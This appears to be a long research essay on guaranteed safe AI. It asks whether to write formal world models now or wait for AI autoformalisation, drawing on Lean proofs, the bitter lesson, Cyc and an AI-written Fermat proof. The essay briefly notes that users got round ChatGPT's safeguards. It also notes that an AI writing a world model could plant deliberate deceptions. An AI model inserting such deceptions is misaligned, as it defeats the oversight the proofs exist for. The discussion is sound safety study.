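# Whether to start formalising the world now or wait for AI to do it

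## What formalising the world would involve and why the timing is disputed

To formalise something is to write definitions, assumptions and claims in a language precise enough for a computer to check what follows from them. Mathematicians do this with theorems, and engineers do it with chips and critical software. Some AI safety researchers want to extend the practice to the physical and human world, including power grids, laboratories and road traffic. They would write formal models of these systems and let a powerful AI system act only when there is a proof, based on the model, that the action is safe. A world-formalisation project would be a large, organised effort to write such models. People disagree about whether to begin one now, because AI systems have become good at formalisation, and work that now takes experts years may soon take very little effort.

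### A model, a specification and a verifier

The design behind most of this discussion is called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can find failures but never rule them out. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper proposes three components meant to provide the kind of quantitative assurance that regulators demand of aircraft and nuclear plants.

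The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification then states mathematically, in the world model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. Finally, a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. At best, the guarantee is a proof that covers every input. Failing that, it may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing time. Without a world model, engineers can only prove how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not whether those outputs would lead to harm.

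One of the paper's examples is a machine that synthesises DNA to order. When an AI system submits a sequence, the specification requires the machine to refuse anything that could help to produce a pathogen or a toxin. The world model has to connect molecular structure with disease, and the verifier has to show that the risk from this particular sequence stays below a cautious bound. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that the world model need not be precise so long as its errors all fall on the safe side. This is her answer to the worry that nobody can write such a model, since predicting what a virus does to a person seems to require simulating the person. The test would compare every protein that the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, to check whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the sequence would pass.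 The same test would block some useful gene therapies, and a toxin would need a different model.

Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, suggests a more modest version in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the only thing left to prove would be that the machine cannot make anything else. The board would judge which sequences are safe, so the formal model would not need to cover the biology. How much of the world anyone must formalise therefore depends heavily on what they choose to specify.

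It also depends on how long the guarantee has to last. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a system is proved safe over n steps of the model, then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, this bound is about 99% after ten steps and about 37% after a thousand. Ammann proposes verifying the powerful controller only over short periods, with a simpler, well-understood controller ready to take over before the system reaches a state it can't recover from.

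### Six levels of world model

"World model" covers very different objects, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- **Level 0:** no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the way developers built the system.
- **Level 1:** a simulator that developers have trained and whose workings nobody can read, a black box.
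- **Level 2:** a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which are models of what causes what, with probabilities attached. People test the generator by checking whether it gives enough weight to particular models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
- **Level 3:** one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts in the field have fully audited.
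- **Level 4:** models of real phenomena that come with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the fundamental laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** no world model again, but for the opposite reason. The specification has to hold in every possible world, so the proof needs no facts about ours.

Engineers already write adequate models by hand for systems whose surroundings they know or control, such as aircraft controllers and some self-driving systems. The paper places fully manual models at Level 4 or 5, but expresses doubt that they can be accurate enough for human users, the world economy or a fragile ecosystem. For these, it suggests that language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which would reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit the program. So in 2024, the people who proposed the design already expected AI to do much of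 the writing.

A single system can mix levels. Its sensors might meet Level 5 while its model of the people around it is at a much lower level. For people, the authors recommend that the model list a set of things a person might do, rather than make a single prediction, and that the verifier check the specification against every one of them. This keeps the model readable, but the resulting guarantees may be too cautious to be useful.

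Critics object that the world is too complex and chaotic to formalise. The paper replies that a model can include its own uncertainty, which the proof then takes into account, and that every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world but leaves them unstated. It also argues that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models are possible. This last argument shows only that an accurate model can exist inside a machine. Level 3 needs one that human experts can read, and the paper calls it "dubious" that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate.

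An early start could make much difference only for the work at Levels 3 and 4, where someone has to choose definitions, audit them and connect them to measurements or physics. A Level 1 simulator comes out of training, so there is little to write in advance.

### Proof assistants and what they leave unchecked

The tools for the proving part exist. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean, the one that most current AI work uses, passes each finished proof to a small trusted core called the kernel. The proof can come from a person, an automatic routine or an untrustworthy AI system, because the kernel checks it in the same way regardless of its source. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) emphasises that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, while one well-known checker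 is only 300 lines of Python.

A small example shows what the kernel leaves open. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) defines a particle in Lean as a bundle of a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is greater than zero, and defines its kinetic energy as E = ½mv². It then states and proves a theorem that E is never negative. The proof replaces E with its definition, cites the fact that the mass is positive, and uses an automatic routine to conclude that a positive number times a square cannot be negative. Lean accepts the proof, and anyone can then build on the theorem.

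The paper separates three questions about such a result: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether the statement expresses the physics its author intended, and whether the assumptions suit the system under study. Lean checks only the first. If the physicist had forgotten the ½, Lean would still accept the theorem, because mv² is never negative either, but the theorem would not be about kinetic energy. If the formula is as intended but a colleague applies it to a proton in an accelerator, nothing in the formal proof would reveal that ½mv² gives the wrong energy close to the speed of light.

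A physicist would catch both mistakes in seconds, because every textbook has the formula and its limits. But a safety specification may have to define "harm", and there is no textbook definition to check that against. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether someone in a borderline case has been harmed.

Autoformalisation is the translation of informal text into formal statements and proofs by an AI system. It covers two tasks that differ considerably in difficulty. AI is well suited to writing a proof for a statement that already exists in Lean, because each failed attempt produces an error message and the system can keep trying as long as someone pays for the computing. Krippendorf and colleagues think people can essentially trust the output if the proof compiles, leaves no gaps, relies only on accepted axioms and proves the intended statement. The last condition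 raises the second of their three questions again, because when an AI system translates the statement itself, no program can compare the result with what the author meant. Typical faults are a definition narrower than the original or an extra assumption that makes the proof easier. Krippendorf and colleagues find language models "slightly more brittle" at this task, but improving.

### What the project would consist of

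Proving is thus one part of the work among several. The table sets out the parts, with the DNA machine as the running case.

| Part | The work | For a DNA synthesis machine |
|---|---|---|
| Language and definitions | Choose a specification language, the formal language for models and specifications, and define the basic objects in it | Define a sequence, a protein, entry into a cell, a pathogen |
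| Translation | Turn papers, manuals and rules into formal statements | State formally which proteins can open which human cells |
| Proofs | Derive the guarantee from the model and the specification | Show that a submitted sequence stays below the risk bound |
| Checks of meaning | Confirm that the formal statements mean what people intended | Have biologists look for dangerous cases that the formal "pathogen" misses |
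| Checks against reality | Compare the model with measurements | Test predicted protein binding in the laboratory |
| Upkeep | Revise the model as knowledge and the world change | Add newly discovered routes into cells |

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research, runs the largest programme in this area that is relevant to nearly all of these parts. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's May 2026 thesis, Ammann asks for a common language for systems that mix software, physical motion and chance, a database that keeps versions of formal models, and tools for people to write and audit those models. The thesis also covers monitors that compare a running system's surroundings with its model, and ways for the affected public to decide what risks are acceptable.

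Keeping a formal model up to date gets the least attention and may matter most over time. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. A traffic model that was accurate at launch would then become outdated because of the system it was used to certify.

Opinion about which part is hardest has shifted. Tegmark and Omohundro divided making provably safe software into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they called the last two "the two really hard steps", and they wanted humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. AI now helps most with proof. Andrew Dickson, a critic quoted in Ammann's reply, had argued that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling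 and specification. Ammann made a similar argument in 2026, saying that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand for themselves.

Some of that work is serial, meaning that better AI does not make it faster, such as laboratory measurements that depend on how quickly cells behave and public consultations that depend on how quickly people respond.

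### Starting now or waiting

The plainest call for an early start is *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (Dalrymple, 2023), an ARIA document that explains why the agency saw an opening in this field. The document lists three beliefs, the third of which is that it will eventually be possible to build mathematically robust, human-auditable models of the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends, and that therefore "we should begin developing such world models today".

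The step from "eventually possible" to "today" needs a premise about how long the work takes, and Dalrymple gives no estimate there. But that premise is easy to supply, and it makes the case a serious one. AI systems dangerous enough to need such guarantees may be only a few years away. A model that people have good reason to trust needs definitions, audits and measurements, and much of that work is slow whatever tools are available. A project that waits for better AI could end up with excellent provers and no trustworthy model to use them on.

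Ammann argues against leaving the whole job to AI even once it can do it, because an AI system that wrote the entire world model could fill it with mistakes or deliberate deceptions. Ammann would have narrow AI assistants suggest edits and counterexamples while human experts write the model and keep it open to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that since nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arise, research should pursue methods that need few resources alongside ambitious ones, so that something useful is ready at any date. Verified sensors and remote off-switches would be worth having even if the larger plan failed.

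The case for waiting is that formalisation by machine is getting cheaper very quickly. Krippendorf and colleagues report that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Machines may soon rewrite, faster and better, anything that people now write by hand in a language designed for human authors. On this view, the money and the scarce experts should go elsewhere until the tools are ready. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI concede part of this, since they expect progress in AI to make good specifications easier to write.

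Almost none of these writers defend waiting to formalise the world. The case for waiting comes mostly from related work. Its best-known version is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which is about building human knowledge into AI systems. ARIA applied similar reasoning when it stopped funding specialised AI for its programme because it expected many of the capabilities "to come online soon by default" (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It expanded its work on formal tools at the same time. A commenter on Ammann's reply addresses world formalisation more directly, reporting that several researchers in the field planned to wait on only part of the work. They meant to do conceptual work now and leave much of the rest to the autoformalisation they saw coming.

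Some people would reject both positions. Another commenter, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and was offered co-authorship, called the agenda "vaporware" and found it laughable that anyone could specify and verify a safety property worth having. Dickson's objection is more awkward for those who want to wait. He argues that if only a superintelligent system can write the world model, help arrives "too late", because the danger the model was meant to contain is already here. Ammann replies that a useful modelling assistant needs no such system, since it would resemble the coding assistants programmers already use. That is plausible for drafting a model but less clearly true for auditing one, because auditing lacks the coding assistant's great advantage of being able to check whether a program runs.

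## The bitter-lesson argument against building models by hand

The bitter-lesson argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay that does not mention formal proof. Sutton reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computing power have outperformed methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin.

Sutton attributes this mostly to the cost of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to plan as though the amount of computing available to them were fixed, in which case almost the only way to improve a program would be to add more human knowledge of the problem. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake those that can't. Researchers could pursue both approaches, but Sutton observes that time spent on one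 is time taken from the other, that people grow attached to their own approach, and that hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less able to benefit from extra computing.

Sutton gives four cases. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to exploit human understanding of the game, and they complained that people didn't play by brute force. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. Researchers' enormous efforts to avoid search proved irrelevant once programs combined large-scale search with a sense of which positions are good, learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs containing knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to programs using hidden Markov models, a statistical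 method that did much more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. Early computer vision looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern networks have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, and a few assumptions about which changes to a picture leave its content the same.

Sutton concludes from these cases that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term", a point people often forget. Progress levels off only later, and the breakthrough then comes from scaling up search and learning.

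Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. Instead, they should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things. But someone writing a formal world model would start by defining space, objects and agents.

### The argument applied to world models

Applied to a world-formalisation project, the argument runs roughly as follows:

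1. When people write knowledge into a system by hand, general methods that use more computing overtake it within a period not much longer than a research project.
2. A hand-written formal model of the world is knowledge of this kind.
3. Computing power and AI capability will keep growing quickly while the project runs.
4. So general methods will produce better world models before the hand-written ones are complete enough to use.
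5. Work that machines overtake before anyone uses it is wasted, unless the machines build on it. In Sutton's cases they seldom did.
6. So people should not start writing world models by hand now.

The third premise is hard to dispute at the moment. The argument depends mostly on the first, which Sutton supports with examples from two board games and two kinds of pattern recognition. These are not much like writing down how the world works, and there is a closer case.

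### Forty years of Cyc

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at an American research consortium, aiming to give computers common sense by writing it down in logic. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) recounts that the first plan was to encode 400 sample encyclopedia articles. Lenat's team soon decided that the useful knowledge was instead what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table.

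Each piece of knowledge went in as an assertion in a logical language called CycL. Slightly simplified, the rule that humans are mortal looks like this:

`(implies (isa ?X Human) (Mortal ?X))`

Here `?X` can be anything, so the line means that if something is a human, it is mortal. An inference program given `(isa Socrates Human)` can then derive `(Mortal Socrates)` and show each step. Assertions also belong to contexts, because "Ronald Reagan is president" was true in 1985 but not in 1995. The team estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes to write, including getting the knowledge from a person and debugging the rule.

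By 1995 the Cyc project had taken a person-century of work, and *CYC* reports about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. *Cyc*, Liu's 2025 obituary for the project, gives later totals of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 a rule.

Lenat planned for people to enter knowledge by hand only until Cyc knew enough to start learning by reading English. In 1990 he expected it to reach that point by about 1995, and in 2001 he predicted it would have 100 million assertions by 2007. Neither prediction came true. In a 2006 test of a system for turning English into CycL, human reviewers judged only about half of the resulting sentences correct. In 2023 people were still checking each axiom by hand before it went into Cyc.

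Two of Cyc's problems matter to anyone planning a similar project. Around 1990 the team found its original language too weak to express ordinary thoughts about beliefs and hypothetical situations, so it moved to a richer logic and had to enter its knowledge again. The second problem was that the richer logic made inference slow. As Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, a general inference program runs much too slowly if its language can express anything that English can. Cyc's developers got round this by writing more than a thousand specialised inference programs. By 2007 they had noticed that the whole system ran faster with the most general one switched off.

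Cyc found paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes it flagging a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit together know each other. At the Cleveland Clinic, it helped turn researchers' questions about heart surgery into database queries. Lenat later said that this project needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the questions were already there. That would be good evidence that a broad store of formal knowledge is useful in new fields, but we have only Lenat's word for it.

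Most of what outsiders know about Cyc has this weakness. Liu finds no evidence that it ever had general intelligence. Davis, who is sympathetic to logical methods, is more careful. He reports that AI researchers generally regard Cyc as an elaborate failure, but his main complaint is that nobody had published a systematic evaluation, so it was impossible to tell what fraction of common sense Cyc covered. He later got a limited view of the system from a set of test questions generated from it. In *Question templates in the CycIC training set* (2020), he describes a huge taxonomy of things and their properties, together with "a random collection of inference techniques". The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram admired the project, but admits in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that he never managed to use it. *Building Trustworthy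 AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that secrecy may explain why Cyc had so little influence outside the company that owned it.

Meanwhile language models learned much of this everyday knowledge from raw text. Lenat's favourite test of understanding used pairs of sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". A reader has to know something about councils and protests to see that "they" refers to different people in the two versions. Language models now pass this test routinely without any of Cyc's assertions, though Lenat thought it required hand-coded common sense. They were still erratic in 2023, when Lenat and Marcus published a paper in which ChatGPT gave contradictory answers, first that Romeo kills himself and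 then that nobody could know whether he dies in the play. But after almost forty years of building Cyc by hand, Lenat proposed in the same paper to join the two kinds of system, with language models helping to translate English into Cyc's logic, which is a form of autoformalisation.

This strongly supports the first premise for the task of writing down everyday knowledge in general. The hand-written store grew slowly, and machines eventually learned to read by another method, without its help. Cyc is weaker evidence about models for safety proofs, because most of its assertions are only true by default. Lenat and Marcus point out that even the rule that every person has a biological mother, who is a different and older person, must have exceptions, or there would already have been infinitely many people. A rule with unlisted exceptions is useful for answering questions, but it could ruin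 a safety proof, because the proof would still go through in exactly the cases where the rule is false. So even if Cyc had met all of Lenat's targets, it would not have been the kind of world model that guaranteed safe AI needs. A model for one DNA synthesis machine, though, would need only a tiny part of Cyc's breadth.

### Who writes the model and who can read it

In all of Sutton's cases, success means performance. We can judge a chess program by whether it wins, and a speech recogniser by whether it gets the words right, without understanding how either works. But a safety proof is only as good as its world model, and people need to be able to examine that model. A trained simulator might predict traffic better than any set of equations and still be impossible for a road engineer to audit.

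Who writes a model is a separate question from what form it takes. Sutton's history, which is about whether people or machines supply the knowledge, gives good reason to expect that machines will write better models than people do. It leaves open whether those models will be neural networks, computer programs or statements in Lean, so concluding that we shouldn't have a formal model would take a separate argument.

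Search made advice about how to play chess well obsolete, but programmers still had to write by hand exactly how the pieces move and what counts as checkmate. Without these definitions, a program could not search millions of positions. In the vocabulary of guaranteed safe AI, the rules of chess are a perfect world model and checkmate is a perfect specification. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own internal model of chess and Go, but it learned from a simulator that people had programmed with the rules and that reported who had won.

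The economist Brad DeLong (2025) raises a related doubt in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*. He accepts that computing power and general methods keep winning, but asks for which problems this is true. One plausible boundary is whether results can be scored, since search and learning need a measure of improvement. A model of protein binding can be scored against laboratory measurements, but a definition of harm has no score that everybody would accept. If that is right, the bitter lesson applies fully to some parts of a world-formalisation project and hardly at all to others.

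Sutton's second claim poses a bigger problem because it concerns the form a model takes. If objects and agents are endlessly complex, any model short enough for a person to read will leave out something important, no matter who wrote it. The usual answer is that a safety model can be crude as long as its errors fall on the safe side, as in Ammann's test for viral proteins. This works only where a crude, cautious model still permits useful actions. That is doubtful for the human world, where Dalrymple and colleagues already expect that machines will have to learn or generate the model. They therefore largely agree with Sutton about who should write it, but they hope it can still be readable by people.

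### Two ways to get a readable model from a machine

One proposed method is to have language models write probabilistic programs. These look like ordinary programs but contain random choices, so running one many times gives a range of outcomes with a probability for each. A program about a pedestrian crossing might give a pedestrian a 0.7 probability of looking up before stepping out, pick a walking speed at random, and then calculate whether an approaching car can stop. An expert can point to the 0.7 and say it is too high for a street with a school.

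Dalrymple and colleagues expect such programs to be readable by default if the language models that write them have learned from human code. Developers could encourage this further by requiring that each piece keep its meaning when translated into plain English and back. They expect accuracy to be the main difficulty, because a language model can write a tidy, plausible program in which the 0.7 has no evidence behind it. Language models have become much better programmers since that paper appeared in 2024, which makes candidate programs easier to produce, but observations of pedestrians are still needed to show which candidate is right.

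The second method learns the model from data, and its main purpose is to avoid overconfidence. Many machine-learning systems make confident mistakes in unfamiliar situations because they have settled on one account of the data when several would fit. Bayesian induction keeps all the accounts. Let T be a theory of how some part of the world works and D the data so far. Bayes' rule gives each theory a weight

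P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T),

where P(T) is the theory's plausibility before the data came in and P(D | T) is how well it predicted them. The probability that an action causes harm is then an average over theories, each counted according to its weight:

P(harm | action, D) = Σ P(harm | action, T) × P(T | D), summed over all T.

Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.9 and implies that an action has a 0.1% risk, while a rival has a weight of 0.1 and implies a 20% risk. The weighted average is about 2.1%. A system that used only the leading theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow an action that a 1% limit should block.

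Nobody can carry out this sum exactly, because there are too many possible theories. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two approximations. One trains a large neural network, called a generative flow network, to propose theories roughly in proportion to their weights. The other, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a large collection of candidate programs and reweights them as data arrive, so that the better ones gradually come to hold most of the weight. The network can also guide the sampling in the second method. Both methods improve with more computing, and developers can restrict them to theories that translate into ordinary language and back with little loss.

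This looks a lot like what Sutton asked for. It leaves discovery to search and learning, which both scale, and people supply only the method and the language in which theories are written. However, the approximation is guaranteed to approach the right answer only as computing power grows without limit, while a safety case has to rest on the error that remains with the computing power actually available. Also, if no theory in the chosen language is close to the truth, the theories' weights will still add up to one, so the system will put its confidence in the least wrong one.

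Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning and a co-author of the 2024 paper, has based a larger proposal on the Bayesian method. His "Scientist AI", set out in 2025, would form theories about the world but take no actions of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the consequences of the actions they recommend. The fullest criticism of the plan for building it comes from a writer who supports its aims.

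### Does the model have to be symbolic?

Worden (2026) notes in *AI and World Models* that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks both for the world model and for the program that draws inferences from it. Worden thinks this defeats the purpose. He argues that engineers trust a device because they have a theory of it that is simple enough to reason with. Tests give them confidence in the theory, which then covers the cases they didn't test. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, they show only that those 120 entries are right, because there is no theory of where the entries came from.

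On this view, a large neural network is in the same position. The only complete theory of it is a list of billions of connection weights, and the only way to predict from them what the network will do is to run it. Engineers can't prove anything general about such a network, so they can't do so for a guardrail made from one. Worden concludes that the world model must consist of symbolic AI or conventional software.

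Parts of the argument are too strong. If the 120 tests are a random sample of the multiplications that people will ask for, then passing all of them does support a general claim, with 95% confidence, that the program fails on fewer than about 2.5% of such requests. That bound doesn't apply if an opponent searches for the bad entries or if the requests change, which are the situations that worry people about powerful AI. Researchers have also proved properties of small neural networks, including some designed for avoiding aircraft collisions, over whole ranges of inputs. Such proofs are very hard to extend to the largest networks, but that difficulty doesn't establish Worden's claim that a workable theory is "literally not possible".

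Worden's argument supports a demand for models that are compact for the amount they explain, and his own example also suggests that "symbolic" is the wrong test. The multiplication table is conventional software and every entry is legible, but it is useless as a basis for proof because it is too long and has no structure to reason with. A language model could easily write a million-line probabilistic program with the same defect, and a reviewer facing Cyc's 30 million rules would not be much better off.

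The best reply to the conclusion comes later in the same paper, where Worden concedes that neural networks might do the inventing after all. Conventional software can check the proofs they produce. It can also check Bayesian inferences by numerical integration, with accuracy that improves predictably with more computation. As an informal trial, Worden asked several AI services to write a program for the area of a circle, given three of the points where it crosses the axes, and to explain why the program was correct. Most succeeded, but some programs were wrong and some explanations did not match their programs. A proof checker could keep rejecting failed attempts until one passed.

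That reply removes most of the objection to neural networks writing formal models, and most of the case for having people write large models by hand. But it doesn't fully cover models of the world. A program that provably follows from the equation of a circle is correct because everybody agrees on that equation, but there is no such equation for what a crowd will do or how people will respond to a persuasive chatbot. Worden insists that a guardrail has to cover these things too, since much of the harm AI might do is social, and calls modelling them "a daunting research challenge, requiring advances in science". In the meantime, he would let the system's permitted scope grow slowly, on the principle that anything the model does not account for should not happen. That rule would probably be workable for a machine that only makes DNA, but a general-purpose assistant would have to refuse many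 requests.

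## What AI can already formalise in mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for waiting, because people and an AI system recently both worked on formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, and we can compare how they did. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat stated it around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. That proof is 129 pages long and relies on a great deal of other mathematics, much of which nobody had written in Lean.

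Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led a project to formalise a modernised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. He has £1 million of public money over five years, and he promised only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians already knew in the 1980s. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic released a Lean proof of the whole theorem, which its AI model Claude wrote in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the work produced 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and used about six billion output tokens (word fragments). Claude is a general-purpose model, not a specialised theorem prover.

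According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics during the run, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, occasionally sent instructions about priorities, such as asking for one theorem "to be done soon".

### How dozens of agents shared the work

The first attempts failed. Dozens of agents, each a copy of the model with its own task, made some early progress but then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind the platform that solved the problem.

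That platform is Prove2Me. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain why the obvious arrangement, in which many agents fill the gaps in a shared set of files, breaks down at scale. When a file changes, Lean has to recompile everything that depends on it, even if the change affects only a proof and not what the theorem says. Agents that edit the same files also get in each other's way. Prove2Me avoids both problems by storing the statement of a theorem separately from its proof:

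1. An agent posts a statement in Lean. Once the platform has published it, nobody can edit it.
2. Another agent either proves the statement outright or posts a "proof-sketch", which derives it from other statements on the platform, including ones that nobody has proved yet.
3. Lean checks that the derivation is valid.
4. Each unproved statement becomes a separate task. An agent can work on it without loading anything that depends on it.
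5. When agents have proved everything that a statement depends on, the platform marks the statement as proved, and the change passes up the graph.

With proof-sketches, agents can work on all three branches of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at once, and each can rely on statements from the other branches long before those statements are proved. The proof supposes there is a counterexample, whose numbers would define an elliptic curve called a Frey curve. One branch, based on work by Barry Mazur, shows that an algebraic object attached to this curve can't break up into smaller pieces. Another, Wiles's argument, shows that the curve is "modular", meaning that numbers calculated from it match the coefficients of a highly symmetric function called a modular form. The third, a theorem of Kenneth Ribet's, then implies that there is a modular form of a kind known not to exist, so there can be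 no counterexample.

Agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before others worked on it, which caught several false statements early. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about.

The agents were much worse at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan gave "1–3 weeks" for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes. Anyone deciding whether to start a formalisation by hand may therefore be misled if they ask a current AI system how long it will take.

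Prove2Me's contribution to the success is hard to determine, because Anthropic's account also mentions a new harness, the software that runs the agents and gives them tools. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* nevertheless describes the platform as the only difference between failure and success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own case studies, where better models and better coordination arrived together and the data can't separate their effects.

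The Prove2Me platform probably did matter, and people designed it. This is consistent with the bitter lesson, because Prove2Me contains no number theory and is a general way to turn more computing into more proof, which is the kind of method Sutton recommends building.

### What the run took from earlier human work

The agents built on knowledge that people had put into earlier systems, which machines seldom did in Sutton's cases. The proof uses Mathlib, the main shared library of formal mathematics in Lean, which people have been writing since 2017 and now has roughly 2.2 million lines. The proof's opening steps follow the detailed written plan that Buzzard's project had published. The agents also adapted 106 files from that project and from flt-regular, an earlier human formalisation of Fermat's theorem for a class of exponents called regular primes.

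Buzzard points out in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that the new argument for Fermat's Last Theorem works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards. The smaller odd primes are all regular, so the earlier formalisation, flt-regular, covers them.

The agents wrote most of the advanced material themselves, including theories of modular curves, Hecke algebras and Néron models that Mathlib lacked. Some of the machinery for Wiles's central step came partly from the Imperial files.

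The 106 files of human groundwork probably saved time but were not necessary. They are fewer than one in 500 of the files in the proof, and the agents produced thousands of others on subjects at least as difficult. There is no direct evidence, however, because nobody has reported a run without the groundwork.

Mathlib is harder to judge. The agents wrote nearly a million lines a day, not counting generated boilerplate, so they could have matched Mathlib's length in under three days. But length is a poor comparison, because about a fifth of the lines in the agents' proof files are copies of declarations from elsewhere in the same proof, while Mathlib includes each declaration only once and in general form. Counting borrowed files would also miss some of Mathlib's help, because it is the largest body of good Lean code that language models could learn from. My guess is that today's models could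 rebuild what they needed from Mathlib, but that they would not have become this good at Lean without it.

If that is right, early formalisation by hand was useful because it gave machines examples and a shared language, even though machines soon outpaced the people who did it. Power grids and road traffic have no equivalent of Mathlib.

### What Buzzard's project still has to do

Buzzard says he still has work to do, and calls it "a naive reaction" to think otherwise. Claude's proof achieves some of what he promised his funder and formalises much more than he promised. But he also promised to add fundamental objects from modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document in which people can explore the modern proof, and that work continues. He doubts that Anthropic will produce such a document, because he expects the company to feel its job is done, and it formalised an older proof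 anyway.

This point concerns Anthropic's interests, not what AI can do. A company could presumably ask its agents for a readable guide to the modern proof, and they might write a good one. The Mathlib contributions are harder to automate, because people have to accept them. The Next Web reports that Mathlib has around 3,000 open contributions, more than 600 of them active in the review queue, and that it does not currently accept reviews by AI. Reviewers are also reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code, since most of what they receive is poor. This work is currently serial, though a change of policy could speed it up.

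Buzzard says that the result "tells us essentially nothing" about the mathematics. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's theorem was right, and most number theorists were certain. He is excited that AI agents could formalise thousands of pages of literature in 11 days. He expects machines to start checking new research as it appears and to expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never properly written down.

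Buzzard's experience supports waiting only when the goal is a complete formal proof. Someone who decided in 2024 to wait for AI instead of formalising Fermat's theorem themselves would have had one within two years without doing the work. They would not have had the library contributions or a proof that people can learn from.

### How quickly the cost is falling

AI has had other successes besides Fermat's theorem. In 2025 the company Math Inc. used its Gauss system to finish formalising the strong prime number theorem, which describes how the primes are distributed and limits the error in that description. Gauss took three weeks to finish the project, which people had worked on for 18 months. Math Inc. later completed a formal proof of the densest ways to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, after human experts had set up the project and done its early development. By August 2026, Claude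 agents could write nearly everything themselves, starting from the published literature and existing libraries.

The best information on cost comes from *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026), a study from Meta. The researchers gave 30,000 Claude agents a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics. Some agents translated chapters into formal statements, others wrote proofs, and others reviewed the results. In a week, the agents produced 130,000 lines of Lean and proved all 340 target results.

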